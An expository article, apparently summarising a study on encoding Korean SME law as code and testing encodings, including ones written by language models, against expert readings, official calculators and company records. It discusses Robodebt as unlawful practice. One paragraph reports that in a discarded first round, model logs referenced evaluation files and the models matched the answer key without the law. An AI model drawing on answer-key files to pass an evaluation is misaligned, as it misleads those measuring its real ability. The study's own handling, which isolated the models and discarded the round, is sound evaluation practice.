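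When the records are used to choose a rule, agreement with those same records is no longer an independent test of it. The Act left the start of the ordinary grace period somewhat unclear, and Bae adopted an earlier start because the records favoured it in 280 of 370 cases. To test the choice, the study divided the companies into two halves, chose the start date using one half, and measured agreement on the other. The earlier start again matched the records better, with 89.2% agreement against 86.8%. This shows that the rule doesn't merely fit a few unusual companies, but companies in both halves could still share a misunderstanding.

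### How the answer key changed language models' scores

The study also had four language models write their own versions of the SME rule: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B. The models received different selections of the law. Bae then scored each program twice, once against the hand-written program and once against the companies' records. These are Gemini's results:

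| Law given to the model | Agreement with the hand-written program | Agreement with the records |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the provisions needed | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| Provisions that a search program selected for the date | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| The same three provisions each time, in the right versions | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| Current law only | 94.5% | 86.3% |
| No law | 93.9% | 86.6% |

The search program's selection scores 2.1 percentage points higher than the fixed list when checked against the hand-written program, but only 0.6 points higher when checked against the records. The order of the last two rows also reverses. Someone who checked only against the hand-written program would have overestimated the value of supplying more law.

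Part of this drop is unavoidable, because the hand-written program itself disagrees with the records in about 11% of cases. Suppose two generated programs give different answers in 100 cases, and the first matches the hand-written program in all of them. Its lead is 100 cases by that standard. If those cases are typical, the records will agree with it in about 89 and with its rival in 11, which leaves a lead of 78. In general, if p is the share of cases in which the hand-written program agrees with the records, the share of the lead that should remain is

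p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 = 2 × 0.891 − 1 ≈ 0.78

For Gemini, only 28% to 60% of the lead remained, depending on the comparison. Much of its gain from the extra law therefore came from matching the hand-written program more closely in cases where that program and the records disagreed. These were often difficult cases near a size limit, but the effect remained after Bae allowed for that. The two Claude models' leads also shrank, while GPT-OSS was far from both answer keys. Bae treats this analysis as exploratory. In the main comparison, which was planned in advance, the search program's selection did not consistently beat the fixed list across the four models.

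Extra law did help when a model lacked a provision it needed. For companies protected by the transitional provision in 2015, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the records in 93.5% of cases when the search program supplied that provision, and in 34.8% of cases when the model was given the fixed list, which omitted it.

Gemini's programs often reached the right answer without the transitional provision, but for the wrong reason. The input data included whether each company had been an SME before 2015, and most of the programs used this fact to start an ordinary three-year grace period. This gives the same results as the transitional provision through 2017, but different results from 2018 onward if protected companies get no grace period. Records from 2015 to 2017 could not have exposed the error, so a simulation that continued into later years would have produced wrong results without warning.

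The models must also have no access to the answer key. Bae discarded a first round of tests because 33 of 78 logs contained references to files used for the evaluation. In that round, models without any legal text named the correct revenue limit in every case. Once the models worked in separate folders, those without legal text named it in 60% of cases.

### What if the practice itself is unlawful?

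Records show what people did, and people may have broken or misunderstood the law. For example, if an encoder had used the agency's Robodebt notices as an answer key in 2018, the unlawful averaging rule would have scored well and a lawful encoding would have scored badly.

Bae accepts that records show how people applied a provision but have no authority over what it means. An encoder needs a reason to keep an encoding that practice contradicts, and still needs a legal argument for one that practice supports. For the disputed Korean sentence, the study bases its legal argument on the wording, the structure of the decree and the aims of the reform. A practising lawyer agreed with the reading but recommended presenting both readings.

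The reply is more convincing for some records than for others, partly depending on who gains from them. A Korean company that reports it is not an SME gives up benefits, and it can't waive the status at will, so its statement probably reflects a real attempt to apply the rule. It could also reflect caution if the company wasn't sure. The robodebt notices, by contrast, brought in money for the government that issued them.

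The number of separate decisions also matters. The 78 Korean companies made their own statements, though some may have used the same advisers. Robodebt's claims against 433,000 people all came from one program, so they reflect a single reading of the law. A large set of records from one automated system therefore adds very little to a small one.

Other records of the same events may also differ. Payslips would have shown that many people's income varied from one fortnight to the next, and tribunals heard appeals against welfare decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing first-instance tribunal decisions on social security that reach significant conclusions of law. An encoder could use these decisions as test cases that the agency did not write.

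A modeller can represent the lawful rule and the official practice separately. In a simulation of robodebt, the norm engine would hold the statutory income rules, while the simulated agency would follow the averaging rule. The agency could send a demand but would lack the legal power to create the debt. The modeller could then count the unlawful demands and study how many people pay, appeal or give up. A single encoding fitted to the agency's records would treat every demand as valid.

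### What each comparison can certify for a simulation

| Comparison | What agreement supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reading | The rules are a defensible interpretation of the law | Other experts or a court may disagree, and the experts may overlook a provision |
| Official calculator or test set | The encoding gives the authority's answers in the cases tested | The authority may have misread the law, or the cases may leave out important situations |
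| Independent records | The encoding matches how people applied the law in the recorded period | The practice may be unlawful, and different rules may fit the same records |

The right comparison depends on the simulation's purpose. To estimate how much a benefit will cost next year, a modeller needs rules that match what the agency pays in practice, so an official calculator or payment records are most useful. To find out how many people an agency treats unlawfully, the modeller needs an expert reading of the law that doesn't depend on the agency's own.

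A draft law has no records yet and often no official calculator, so only expert reading can test its new provisions directly. A modeller can still use existing records to test the rules that the draft leaves unchanged. For the Korean reform of 2015, a modeller could have encoded the old size limits first, compared the results with companies' past reports, and corrected the errors in the data and the unchanged rules. The modeller could then have added the new limits and the transitional provision, with lawyers checking each change.
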